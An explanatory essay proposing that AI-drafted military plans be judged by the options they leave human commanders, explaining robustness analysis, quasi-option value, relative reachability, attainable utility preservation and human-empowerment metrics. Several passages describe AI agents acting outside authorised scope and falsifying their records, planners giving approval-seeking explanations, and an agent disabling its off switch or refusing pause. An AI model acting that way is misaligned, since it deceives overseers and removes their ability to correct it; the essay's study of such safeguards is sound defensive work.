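# Testing military plans by the options they leave to human commanders

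## Reviewing a plan whose reasons cannot be checked

Testing a military plan by the options it leaves is a proposed safeguard for armed forces that let an artificial intelligence (AI) system plan their operations. The reviewer sets aside the system's reasons for the plan and asks which orders the human commanders could still give afterwards that their troops would have a real chance of carrying out. The scoring would use relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, two measures from AI safety research of how much a software agent's action changes what remains possible. Nobody appears to have published a trial of either measure on a military plan, so the case for the military version rests on theory, experiments with software agents and what staffs already do by other means.

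Here, "planner" means the AI system that proposes a plan, and "commander" means the human who, with a human staff, must approve the plan and live with its results.

A plan is hard to review when the planner is better at planning than the people who check its work. Suppose it proposes to move the only reserve away from the sector where every staff officer expects the attack. The planner may have correctly worked out that the attack there will be a feint, or it may have misread the enemy. Or its training may have given it an aim that nobody intended, and the move serves that aim. The written order would be the same in all three cases, and staff who could tell them apart by studying the map would have little need for the planner.

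Past campaigns offer little help, because winning plans have often looked unsound. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes how the analyst Joshua Epstein used battles such as Austerlitz in 1805 and the invasion of France in 1940 to argue that a side with weaker numbers can still win. Rejecting every plan that failed the usual comparison of numbers would have ruled out some of the best ones.

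If staff ask the planner to explain its plan, the explanation is one more output of the same system. If training rewarded the planner for plans that staff approved, it also rewarded whatever explanations won that approval, and those need be true only where staff could have caught a false one. An explanation can also be wrong without any intent to deceive, because a system can reach a plan by one process and produce the explanation by another. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, contrast older decision aids, which apply written rules that an officer can trace back to doctrine, with models that learn to go straight from raw data to a recommendation. They consider the missing explanation a significant concern in a profession where somebody has to justify the decision. Their own design would combine the two approaches. That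 would help staff check the steps the rules govern, but not the judgements that a learned model feeds into those rules.

AI agents have already acted outside their authorised scope, though in a software test rather than a war. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents under evaluation in July 2026 took "dangerous actions that no human directed". In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents had gone ahead after recognising that they were out of scope, and that some had falsified parts of their own records. The investigators had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

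Under the proposed approach, the staff judges a plan by the choices it would leave the commander, not by the planner's reasoning. It works out what the situation would be once the troops had carried out the plan's orders, then asks whether the force could still withdraw, change its main effort, or stop if the government wanted a ceasefire. If the plan turns out to be a mistake, a commander who still has most of these choices will have some way to recover, while one who has lost most of them may not.

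This kind of review assumes that people who cannot tell whether a plan is good can still tell what it will use up. This is plausible, because officers know how to count bridges, fuel and uncommitted troops, and predicting whether a bridge will be standing after engineers are ordered to destroy it is much easier than predicting who will win a campaign. The assumption becomes weaker the further ahead the staff has to forecast. Gallitelli, following the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, stresses that neither side can predict the effects of its own actions with certainty, because the opponent reacts to them. If only the planner can foresee those reactions, the staff must again trust the planner, this time about the plan's consequences.

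Putting a number on the answer brings a further risk. Gallitelli gives the standard example, the American command's use of enemy dead to measure progress in Vietnam. Units inflated the count to please their superiors, and even an accurate count would not have measured the Viet Cong's determination to keep fighting. Gallitelli cites General Douglas Kinnard's finding that only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the body count an effective measure. A score for lost options could likewise be distorted by those who supply the figures, or fail to measure what matters. The planner should therefore not supply the figures for its own score, and the commander should know which orders the scorers left off the list.

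### How a staff reviews a plan now

In a hypothetical case, a brigade is on the near bank of a river crossed by two road bridges. The enemy is coming from the far side, and the brigade has one battalion in reserve. Its *mission* (its task and purpose) is to keep the enemy off the near bank for ten days so that a division can assemble behind it.

Park and colleagues, drawing on published doctrine, divide planning into four steps. In mission analysis, the staff works out what the task requires and what forces, terrain and limits it has to work with. It then develops *courses of action*, which are candidate ways of carrying out the mission. For example, the brigade's officers might draft course A, which keeps both bridges standing under guard, with explosives in place, and holds the reserve midway between them. The planner might offer course B, which destroys both bridges on the first day and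 sends the reserve eighty kilometres south. The third step is analysis, usually by wargame, in which some officers play the enemy and the staff talks through moves and countermoves. Finally, the commander compares the results and decides. This decision is called *approval*, and the commander who gives it is responsible for the outcome.

A course of action also provides for what might happen along the way. A *branch* is a prepared alternative within the operation. For example, if the enemy finds the ford upstream, the reserve moves north. A *sequel* is a follow-on operation, which here might be a counter-attack across the northern bridge once the division has arrived. A *decision point* is a place or moment at which the commander must choose. If the engineers need two hours to fire the charges, the commander must decide whether to blow the northern bridge when enemy armour is still two hours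 away, and waiting longer amounts to deciding against it. For American staffs, joint and Service doctrine is the authority on these terms, and the U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026) is a primer on that doctrine.

A plan's branches and sequels are already a short list of orders that the commander expects to want later. Course B rules out one of them, a counter-attack across the bridge, because it destroys the bridge. The proposal is to measure this kind of flexibility, which is recommended in doctrine but not measured.

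The present review is poorly suited to judging a plan that its reviewers could not have thought of. A wargame tests a course of action against the enemy moves that occur to the staff. Park and colleagues note that a plan depends heavily on the enemy courses of action that intelligence officers anticipate, and that an error there carries through into the plan itself. A superior planner might base its whole plan on an enemy move that nobody on the staff had considered, and the wargame would then not show whether the plan was sound. Lack of time makes this worse. Park and colleagues argue for automating the work because of faster manoeuvre, longer weapon ranges, and more information than a staff can process, but these are also reasons to expect that the staff will have less time to check the result.

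It is hard for outsiders to judge how near any of this is. Park and colleagues say that military secrecy hides how mature the systems under development are. They cite reports that the U.S. military's Maven Smart System, an intelligence analysis platform, uses Anthropic's language model Claude to help prioritise targets, a much more limited task than planning a campaign. Gallitelli uses COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action, as a case study and concludes that human judgement must stay indispensable. That seems right for today's systems, but it helps less in the case considered here, where humans can no longer judge the plan.

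### States, policies and value

The measures that would be used for scoring come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Readers need only a few terms from the field to understand these measures, and the brigade example can illustrate each term.

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment: which bridges stand, where the reserve is, how much fuel remains, what the enemy is doing. An *action* is anything the agent can do in a state, and it leads, partly by chance, to another state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent might meet. Course A with all its branches written out is roughly a policy ("if armour reaches the ridge, destroy the northern bridge; otherwise wait"). A bare timetable of moves is much more limited because it gives no action once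 events depart from it.

A planner is trained to increase a number called the *reward*. A natural choice for the brigade would be one point for each day on which no enemy unit is on the near bank. Under that reward, a standing bridge earns nothing and adds danger, so course B looks excellent. The commander hopes to launch a counter-attack on day eleven, but nobody included it in the reward, so a planner could score perfectly and still ruin that operation.

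*Discounting* reduces the value of a reward the further off it is. With a discount factor of 0.9 a day, a point due tomorrow is worth 0.9 today, and a point due in a week is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

The *value* of a state is then the highest discounted total that any policy would collect from there, on average:

V(s) = max over policies of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here s is the state, r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards today, tomorrow and the day after, γ (gamma) is the discount factor, and E means the average over everything that chance might do. An equivalent form looks only one step ahead:

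V(s) = max over actions of E[ r + γV(next state) ]

In this second form, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the position it leads to. Options affect the value of that position.

The same calculation with a different goal shows how course B makes it harder for the brigade to cross the river. In this illustration, the reward is one point on the day a battalion reaches the far bank, and nothing otherwise. While a bridge stands, the crossing takes a day and the value is 0.9. With both bridges down, engineers could lay a floating bridge in five days and the battalion could cross on the sixth, but enemy fire gives them only an even chance of finishing, so the value is 0.5 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.27. The battalion could instead use the ford upstream, which takes three days and has a 60% chance of success, for a value of 0.6 × 0.9³, or about 0.44. If the battalion has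 time to try only one of these, the value is the higher of the two, 0.44. Course B has therefore roughly halved the value of the brigade's position for crossing, while raising its value for keeping the enemy out. A state has a separate value for each goal, so a planner that pursues one goal can reduce the state's value for others without its own score reflecting the loss.

The figure of 0.44 applies only if the brigade thinks of using the ford. If it overlooks the ford, the figure is 0.27, because the definition assumes the best possible policy and people do not always find it. Commanders also never see the whole state, whereas a software agent in a small test world often can. Gallitelli lists unreliable information among the reasons Clausewitz distrusted fixed formulas for war, and errors in a commander's map would make any value calculated from it wrong.

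### Harm, irreversibility and lost options

Course B does three kinds of damage at once, so they are easy to confuse. It causes *harm*, which means leaving somebody worse off, because villagers on the far bank lose the road to their hospital. The demolition is also *irreversible* for the brigade's purposes, because rebuilding a bridge would take longer than the campaign will last, and nobody can restore the earlier situation in that time. Finally, the commander loses an *option*, because an order to cross in a day, which troops could have carried out yesterday, would now fail.

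Each of these can occur alone. Suppose the brigade cuts the town's electricity for two nights to hide its movements. This harms the people left in the cold and dark, but the power returns and no later order becomes harder to carry out. Now suppose engineers go to an empty quarry and detonate captured shells that fit none of the brigade's guns. This cannot be undone, but it harms no one and the brigade could not have fired the shells. Last, suppose the reserve battalion drives eighty kilometres south and waits there. This harms no one, and the commander can order it back at any time. But while it is away, the commander loses the option of using it to reinforce the northern bridge if the enemy attacks in the north.

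Reviewers who looked only for lost options would approve the blackout. They would also approve a plan to shell a crowded street, provided that the shelling left the brigade's later orders as feasible as before, so legal review and the commander's own conscience would still be needed to prevent such an attack. Reviewers who looked only for irreversibility would object to the captured shells, and by the same logic to every round the brigade fired, but would miss the reserve's move south. A check on options would catch that move. It might still be a good move, but the commander would know that it reduced later options and could ask for the battalion to stop halfway.

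The measure also has to distinguish the enemy's options from those of one's own side. An army exists mostly to take options away from the enemy, so a measure that treated every lost option alike would score a successful defence of the river as a severe failure.

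## How lost options are measured

### Counting the good endings that remain

The oldest of these measures comes from operational research, the use of mathematics to plan industrial and military operations. It counts how many good plans remain open after the first steps are taken. In *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions*, Gupta and Rosenhead (1968) studied an industrial expansion programme that needed sites for new factories over a number of years. The plan that looked best at the start might look poor a few years later, when the first factories had already been built. Gupta and Rosenhead therefore advised choosing the early, irreversible steps so as to keep as many good plans open as possible.

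Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, defines the robustness of a first commitment d as a ratio:

r(d) = n(S_d) / n(S)

Here S is the set of options with acceptable results at the end of the planning period, S_d is the subset of S still compatible with d, and n gives the number of options in a set.

Suppose the brigade's staff lists twelve situations it would accept at the end of the month. In some, the brigade still holds the near bank, and in others it has crossed the river or withdrawn in good order. If course A leaves nine of the twelve within reach, its robustness is 9/12, or 0.75. If course B leaves three, its robustness is 0.25.

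A working paper from the early 1980s by the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) shows how this measure can lead to a different choice from picking the best-looking plan. It applies the formula from a 1972 article by Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta to an imaginary developing country with nine possible programmes. Each would build up five industries and raise income per head by the same amount, so the cheapest looks best. It costs $780 million and includes industry A. Only one other programme includes A, so a country that starts with A keeps two of the nine programmes open and scores 0.22. Industry G is in seven of the nine, for a score of 0.78, but the cheapest programme with G costs $800 million. If every forecast comes true, a country that starts with G will have spent at least $20 million more to keep options it did not use.

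A programme gets onto UNIDO's list only if it passes certain tests, such as one on employment, so the ratio compares first steps towards acceptable plans only. This matters for plan review because a course of action that fails the mission should get no credit for the outcomes it keeps open.

UNIDO also adjusts the formula for how other actors, in its case other countries, react to the first step. It subtracts the good endings that their reactions close off. If the enemy would respond to course A by shelling the roads to the bridges, and this would rule out two of the nine good endings, the robustness of course A falls from 0.75 to 7/12, or 0.58. Where several futures are possible, planners calculate the ratio for each and take the average, weighted by probability. When the probabilities are unknown, UNIDO gives advice that it likens to maximin, the rule of picking the choice whose worst outcome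 is least bad. Maximin is probably the safer rule against an enemy, who will look for the most damaging reaction.

Critics usually object that the ratio ignores what the options are worth. Dyson and Oliveira (2007), in *Flexibility, Robustness and Real Options*, draw a decision tree in which one possible first step keeps two of six desirable endings open and another keeps five. The step that keeps five looks far better, but it rules out an ending that may be highly desirable. They point out that Rosenhead wanted the scores to start people thinking about their predicament, not to be followed slavishly.

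The count also depends on how finely the staff divides the list. Suppose course A rules out one of the three endings that course B keeps, and the staff splits that ending into ten versions that differ only in where the reserve camps. The list grows from twelve endings to twenty-one. This reverses the ranking, although nothing on the ground has changed. Course B now keeps twelve endings and scores 0.57, while course A still keeps nine and scores 0.43.

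A human staff might inflate the score by accident, but a planner rewarded for high scores might learn to inflate it by proposing courses that keep many trivial endings open. *Are Robustness Measures Robust?*, a paper from the research institute RAND, recommends robustness as an aim but criticises attempts to build a measure of it into an optimisation. That criticism applies to any scheme that trains a planner on the score, because a planner is an optimiser.

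### Putting a value on waiting

Economists faced the same problem when studying land preservation, and they assigned values to the outcomes. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, considered a choice between developing land permanently and leaving it alone for now. The benefits are uncertain today, but people will know more about them later. Comparing only the average results of the two choices undervalues leaving the land alone, because it leaves out the chance to choose later with better information. Economists call the amount of this undervaluation the *quasi-option value*.

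Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as the difference between two averages. Applied to a bridge that the brigade might destroy a week from now, his formula becomes:

quasi-option value = E[ max(keep, destroy) ] − max( E[keep], E[destroy] )

"Keep" and "destroy" stand for what each choice would turn out to be worth, and E is again an average. The first term is the average result when the commander learns both values before choosing, and the second is the average result when the commander has to choose using only the averages. The difference can never be negative, because a commander who knows both values can still make the choice that is better on average.

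The following figures are invented and use a scale on which keeping the bridge is worth 0. The brigade has a 0.2 chance of needing the bridge later.

| Choice | Bridge not needed (0.8) | Bridge needed (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy it now | 10 | −20 | 4.0 |
| Wait a week, learn nothing, then destroy it | 8 | −20 | 2.4 |
| Wait a week, learn, destroy it only if not needed | 8 | 0 | 6.4 |

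Destroying the bridge now is worth 4.0, which is better than 0, but waiting to find out is worth 6.4. The quasi-option value is what the information adds for somebody who is waiting anyway. Waiting without the information is worth 2.4, so the quasi-option value is 6.4 − 2.4, or 4.0.

Some authors use the same name for a different subtraction. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, subtracts the value of the best choice available today from the value of waiting. That gives 6.4 − 4.0, or 2.4. (Waiting without learning is also worth 2.4, by coincidence.) A week's delay loses 1.6, because destroying the bridge without the information is worth 4.0 today and only 2.4 next week. The information is worth 4.0, and subtracting the 1.6 lost to delay leaves 2.4. Anyone who reports a quasi-option value to a commander should say which of these figures it is.

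The gain from waiting depends on learning something. If the staff will either get an answer within the week or learn nothing, the chance of an answer must be above 40 per cent for waiting to be better than destroying the bridge now. Waiting also has to be safe, a point the OECD chapter makes about climate policy, where delay avoids irrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. At the river, the enemy might seize the bridge while the staff is collecting information. If the brigade would lose 20 as a result, a one-in-eleven chance of this happening is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting.

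Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that this kind of option value can never exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. He also found that some of the results change when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how much of a forest to clear. The rule that people should be more cautious about irreversible steps when they expect to learn more may then not hold. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the rule holds more widely than economists had recognised, but identifies conditions in which it fails. A military staff can therefore rely on the rule for an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to destroy a bridge, but has to be more careful when deciding how much of a fuel reserve to commit.

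Unlike the robustness ratio, quasi-option value deals with the objection about worth, but it requires much more information. Someone must supply a probability and a value for each outcome, and in the case that matters here the planner may be the only one able to do so. Including quasi-option value may also change a decision less than the basic estimates of value do. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation but affected the decision considerably less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth.

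Can it be reasonable to want more options without knowing what they are for? The economist David Kreps gave an answer in 1979. He considered people who choose between menus now and will pick an item from their menu later. He assumed that a menu is never worse than a smaller menu it contains. He also assumed that if some extra items add nothing to a menu, they add nothing to any larger menu that contains it. Anyone whose preferences fit these conditions behaves as if there were a list of possible future circumstances, and as if a menu's value were the sum, over that list, of the best item it offers in each:

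V(menu) = Σ over circumstances of max over items of U(item, circumstance)

U is the worth of an item in a given circumstance. An item adds value only if it would be the best one available in some circumstance, so listing ten equally good versions of the same camp site adds no more value than listing one. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable list of circumstances exists, and a staff would still have to write it.

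Kreps's first assumption, that an extra option never makes its owner worse off, is also less safe in war than in a restaurant. An attacker who sees that a garrison can retreat may expect it to do so, and attack for that reason. The open line of retreat then leaves the garrison worse off, and none of the measures in this section allows for that.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, were trying to stop software agents from doing needless damage on the way to a goal. In their standard example an agent has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward does not mention the vase, so the agent walks straight through it. Designers cannot list everything an agent should leave intact. The researchers, who worked at DeepMind, therefore subtracted a general penalty from the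 reward:

reward − β · d(current state; baseline state)

The baseline is the state used for comparison, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d measures how far the current state differs from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the resulting penalty. With a suitable β, the agent goes around the vase because the detour reduces its reward very little, but it still breaks eggs to make an omelette because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

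To define d, they begin with the reachability of one state, y, from another, x:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[ γᴺ ]

N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor as before. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y, 0 if it can never get there, and between 0 and 1 if the journey is long or uncertain. The values worked out earlier for crossing the river, 0.9 with a bridge and 0.44 with only the ford, are reachabilities. If γ is 1, time doesn't matter and reachability is the best chance of ever arriving, which is 1 with the bridge and 0.6 with only the ford.

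The simplest deviation measure is *unreachability*, which is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline:

d_UR = 1 − R(current state; baseline state)

A penalty based on whether an agent can return to an earlier state discourages irreversible acts, but it does not grow with the damage. An agent that breaks one vase can never return to the state in which all the vases were whole, so it receives the maximum penalty of 1, the same as an agent that breaks a hundred. After breaking the first vase, the agent therefore has no reason to be careful with the other ninety-nine. In war, nobody can recover burnt fuel or spent time, so nearly every plan would receive the maximum penalty and commanders could not use the score to compare them.

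Krakovna and colleagues therefore look at every state the agent might want to reach, not only the baseline, and average the losses. This is *relative reachability*:

d_RR = (1/|S|) · Σ over states s of max( R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0 )

|S| is the number of possible states. For each one, the formula takes its reachability from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the current state. A positive difference is a loss and goes into the average, while a negative difference is a gain and counts as zero.

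Their worked example has two vases and four states: both whole, only the first whole, only the second whole, and both broken. From the baseline, with both vases whole, the agent can reach all four states. If it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole. Without discounting, the penalty is the fraction of states lost, which is 0.5. If the agent breaks both vases, it loses three of the four states and the penalty is 0.75.

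The same arithmetic shows that the measure barely separates moderate damage from severe damage. Each additional broken vase halves the number of states that remain reachable, so an agent that breaks k vases receives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, however many vases there are in total. The penalty is 0.5 for one vase and almost exactly 1 for a hundred, as intended, but it is already 0.999 for ten. If a staff applied the measure to every possible state of a road network, destroying the first few bridges would incur most of the maximum penalty, and destroying more would add little. Comparing a short list of useful states would avoid this particular problem.

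Relative reachability ignores gains partly so that an agent is free to improve things. Engineers who build a floating bridge make new states reachable, and a penalty for this would discourage useful work. Ignoring gains also stops them from cancelling losses, because the formula sets each gain to zero before it averages. Suppose only the first vase breaks when the agent acts, whereas only the second would have broken without the agent. The same number of states is reachable in both cases, but they are different states. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.25 for the lost state in which only the first vase is whole.

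A measure of the total amount of choice can miss the loss of a particular option. Krakovna and colleagues make this objection to *empowerment*, an older measure of how much control an agent has over what happens next. If the agent swaps one object for another and destroys the first, its empowerment can stay the same. A plan that gave the brigade a second supply road but removed its only way to retreat could likewise look neutral.

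The measure can also discount options that take longer to reach. A reserve battalion that drives eighty kilometres south can drive back, so without discounting, its move would usually not lower the score. With discounting, the score falls because the northern bridge is now a day further away. The discounted version is more useful to commanders, because an option that becomes available only after the battle is of little use. However, someone has to choose the discount factor, and a fixed daily rate works poorly when there is a deadline. If the enemy will attack tomorrow, a day's delay may make an option nearly worthless.

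### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) begins with a designer who may have given an agent the wrong reward. For example, a factory robot following a mistaken reward breaks an expensive machine. The designer corrects the reward the same evening, but the machine is still broken. It would have been better if the robot had kept its ability to pursue the right goal, whatever that turned out to be.

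Nobody can specify the right goal in advance, so the method uses a set of stand-ins, called *auxiliary* goals. It assumes that an action that makes one goal harder to reach tends to make others harder too. For example, breaking a machine makes it harder to produce any of the parts it could make. An agent that avoids damaging its prospects for many goals will therefore probably avoid damaging them for a goal that nobody wrote down. Turner and colleagues drew their auxiliary goals at random, and the approach still worked in small test worlds.

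For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted total the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) then uses three formulas:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

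The penalty adds up how much the action changes the agent's prospects for each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. R is the ordinary reward for the task. Suppose the agent commands the brigade and has three auxiliary goals. The values for crossing come from the earlier example, ignoring demolition time. The other values are invented.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Destroy both bridges | Change |
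|---|---|---|---|
| Cross to the far bank | 0.90 | 0.44 | −0.46 |
| Keep the enemy off the near bank | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Withdraw to the west | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The penalty is 0.46 + 0.25, or 0.71. The scale is the sum of the "do nothing" column, 2.20. Dividing the penalty by the scale gives 0.32.

The penalty is divided by the scale because the points in a goal are arbitrary. If the designer had awarded a hundred points for each success instead of one, the penalty and the scale would both be a hundred times larger, and the result would still be 0.32. Designers can also use the penalty for a mild action as the scale, so the score shows how many times worse the proposed action is.

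The weight λ (lambda) sets how much of the task reward the agent should give up to avoid such changes. Turner and colleagues suggest reading it, loosely, as the designer's belief about how wrong the reward might be. If an action would leave the agent unable to achieve any auxiliary goal, every Qᵢ(s, a) is zero, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent loses λ. In their test worlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, after which the agent could do nothing more. The net reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

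In the table, more than a third of the AUP penalty comes from the brigade getting better at holding the river, which is its mission. If only losses counted, the result would be 0.46/2.20, or 0.21. Krakovna and colleagues count the penalty on gains as a disadvantage of penalising every difference, since it can keep an agent from making changes that people want.

Turner and colleagues accept that drawback because a measure that counts only losses would not penalize an agent for disabling its off switch. Suppose the agent will be shut down if it does nothing. Once off, it can achieve no goal, so its prospects under "do nothing" are close to zero. Disabling the switch improves its prospects for almost every goal, so there is no loss to penalize, even though people can no longer correct the agent. A measure that counts any difference would impose a large penalty.

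Even so, the one-step formula can fail in this case. Suppose a single auxiliary goal gives one point for every step in which the agent is still running, with a discount factor of 0.996, so that running forever is worth 250 points. Suppose also that the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it does nothing on the first, it can still disable the switch on the second, and Q is calculated as if it will, because that is the best way to pursue the auxiliary goal. Disabling the switch immediately and waiting a step therefore have nearly the same value, and the penalty is 1 point when it should be about 250. The remedy is to compare the two cases several steps later, assuming the agent does nothing further in either. By then, the agent is still running if it disabled the switch on the first step and off if it did not.

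The argument about gains depends on whose abilities the measure covers. A planner that gains abilities may be escaping control, which its commander would want to know, but gains in the commander's abilities are usually good. A measure of the commander's options could also detect a disabled shutdown switch without counting gains, because the order to shut the planner down would no longer work.

AUP and relative reachability are closely related. Krakovna and colleagues write both in one general form:

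d = Σ over x of w(x) · f( V_x(baseline) − V_x(current) )

For relative reachability, x runs over states and V_x is how reachable state x is. For AUP, x runs over auxiliary goals and V_x is how well the agent could pursue goal x. The weights w(x) produce an average, and f either keeps only losses or counts every difference. Either rule works with either measure.

AUP becomes relative reachability if it has one auxiliary goal for every possible state, worth 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, and counts only losses in the value of these goals, not gains. The agent must be able to collect each point only once, or a goal whose state it could revisit would be worth more than 1. With that limit, the value of each goal is the reachability of its state.

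The average loss equals 1 minus the robustness ratio if the calculation includes only the acceptable end states, treats each as either reachable or not, and assumes that all of them were reachable beforehand. Course A then loses 0.25 and course B loses 0.75. The measures from AI safety can therefore be seen as extending a fifty-year-old planning tool by adding probability, time and a comparison with what would have happened anyway.

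### What the calculations take for granted

Each measure needs a model that predicts the results of an action. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, a perfect simulator supplied the results of doing nothing. AUP can learn its Q-values by trial and error, but an army cannot fight the same campaign thousands of times, so it would need a simulation too. The economists' version also needs the probability of each possible outcome. A commander who sees only "0.32" cannot notice an error in the model that produced it.

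The measures also need a list of states or goals, and for relative reachability the full list is too long to use. If twenty units can each be in any of ten places, they can be arranged in 10²⁰ ways, and the exact calculation compares every arrangement with every other. Krakovna and colleagues say this calculation is impractical for anything more complex than small grid worlds, and suggest using a set of representative states. They also offer a version that gives partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target. This would suit military use, since a commander who wants a battalion on a certain ridge will normally accept a neighboring ridge.

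AUP needs only one calculation per goal, which should make it easier to scale up. Turner and colleagues speculate that a small number of task-related goals would be enough when an agent cannot see the whole situation. This is a guess about software agents, and a short list is risky because the score does not measure the loss of anything left off the list.

By default, everything on the list counts equally. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states far more than others and propose adding weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. They also point out that reachability reflects how long it takes to get to a state but not what else is lost along the way. If the battalion could still reach the far bank tomorrow, but only by losing half its soldiers, the far bank would count as just as reachable as if the crossing were safe.

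The assumption that matters most for plan review is harder to see in the formulas. R and Q both take the maximum over the agent's own policies, so they measure what the agent itself could still do. Suppose course B includes a ford crossing that works only if the planner directs forty vehicles minute by minute under fire. Relative reachability and AUP would both treat the far bank as reachable, but the staff, acting without the planner, might not get a single vehicle across.

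## Scoring a campaign by what commanders could still do

To find out whether the staff could cross at the ford without the planner, a reviewer has to measure what people can do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that relative reachability and AUP don't measure this. The plan's score has to depend on what a commander and staff could achieve with the skills, information and time they would actually have.

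### Measuring the abilities of people

The nearest research concerns machines that help a person without knowing what the person wants. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) rewarded an assistant for increasing a person's *empowerment*, roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states the person can bring about. In one illustration, a robot controls four doors. Opening all four gives the person no more control than opening the right two, because a third is too small to walk through and the fourth leads somewhere the person can already reach. By the same reasoning, a line of retreat too narrow for a brigade's vehicles is not an option, and a second road to the same crossing counts only to the extent that it makes arrival more likely.

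Du and colleagues also tested the idea in a small grid world, where four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person trying to reach a goal that the assistant could not see. One kind of assistant guessed the goal from the person's movements. When it chose between two candidate goals, one of them correct, the person succeeded in all 100 trials. When the true goal was missing from its list, the success rate fell to 55 per cent, because the assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the goal. With an assistant that increased empowerment instead of guessing, the person succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the assistant guessed well. A planner that assumes one future order runs the same risk as the guessing assistant. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extended the approach to language models, with the assistant writing the predictable parts of a text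 or program and leaving the important decisions to the person.

Heitzig and Potham object that this kind of empowerment has no clear meaning in terms of goals and makes no allowance for human error. They start instead from how well a person could attain each of many possible goals:

C(s) = 1 if the goal holds in state s; otherwise γ · E[ C(next state) ]

As before, γ is a discount factor and E an average over what might happen. There is no "max" in this formula. The average assumes that the person pursues the goal as people really do, mistakes included, while everyone else behaves as expected and the AI system follows its own policy. C is therefore a discounted probability of success. The person's power is then:

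I(s) = log₂ Σ over goals of C(s)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham argue for setting the exponent ζ (zeta) to 2, which squares the probability of attaining each goal and so favours reliable options. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of four goals they choose has 2 bits of power. Two certain goals give 1 bit, and four goals with even chances give 0 bits.

Because the metric accounts for mistakes, adding options can reduce a person's power. In Heitzig and Potham's model of an error-prone chooser, the best number of options when ζ is 2 is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person picks the intended option. That is about six options for β = 2. A plan with forty prepared branches may therefore give a tired commander fewer usable options than a plan with six.

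Heitzig and Potham's paper is theoretical and leaves empirical tests to a companion paper. They acknowledge that an AI system trying to increase human power might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them coordinate. It might also sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it, or gain more power for itself than it gives to them. They are unsure whether to call these effects undesirable, because the effects would occur only where they increased human power as the metric defines it.

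For a commander, I think the false beliefs are plainly undesirable.

No one can safely plan around a flank that holds only because each battalion wrongly believes the other will stand. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, counts a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate. On that view, if the planner misleads a commander about where the reserve is, the commander has lost the use of it, even if it happens to be in the right place.

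### The procedure

No published study appears to have tested measures of human empowerment, relative reachability or AUP on a military plan. Published tools for generating and wargaming courses of action mostly rate them by feasibility, likely results and use of resources. The procedure below is therefore a proposal. It combines parts of the earlier measures and produces the *option-loss score*.

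The staff first lists orders that the commander might later receive or want to give, each of which needs a test of success. "Withdraw all three brigades behind the river within five days, with nine-tenths of their vehicles" is specific enough to estimate, but "keep freedom of manoeuvre" is too vague. Writing the acceptable losses into the order also stops a ruinous withdrawal from counting as a success.

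Theory supports scoring a list of orders instead of only the most likely one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses an agent that learns its true objective only after a delay, and proves that the agent should meanwhile stay able to complete a wide range of plausible objectives. A commander is in a similar position if the government may change its war aims in the third week. However, the proof concerns an agent that will carry out the objective itself, while here the staff will have to do it.

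For each order, estimators then judge its *attainability*, the probability from 0 to 1 that the force could carry it out. They do this twice, once for the situation after the plan and once for the baseline. The score is:

option-loss score = Σ over orders of w · max( attainability under baseline − attainability after plan, 0 )

The weights w add up to 1, and with equal weights the score is a plain average. Like relative reachability and AUP, the score is what *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of impact measures, calls a value-difference measure. It counts only losses, as relative reachability does, but it compares the abilities of the commander's force.

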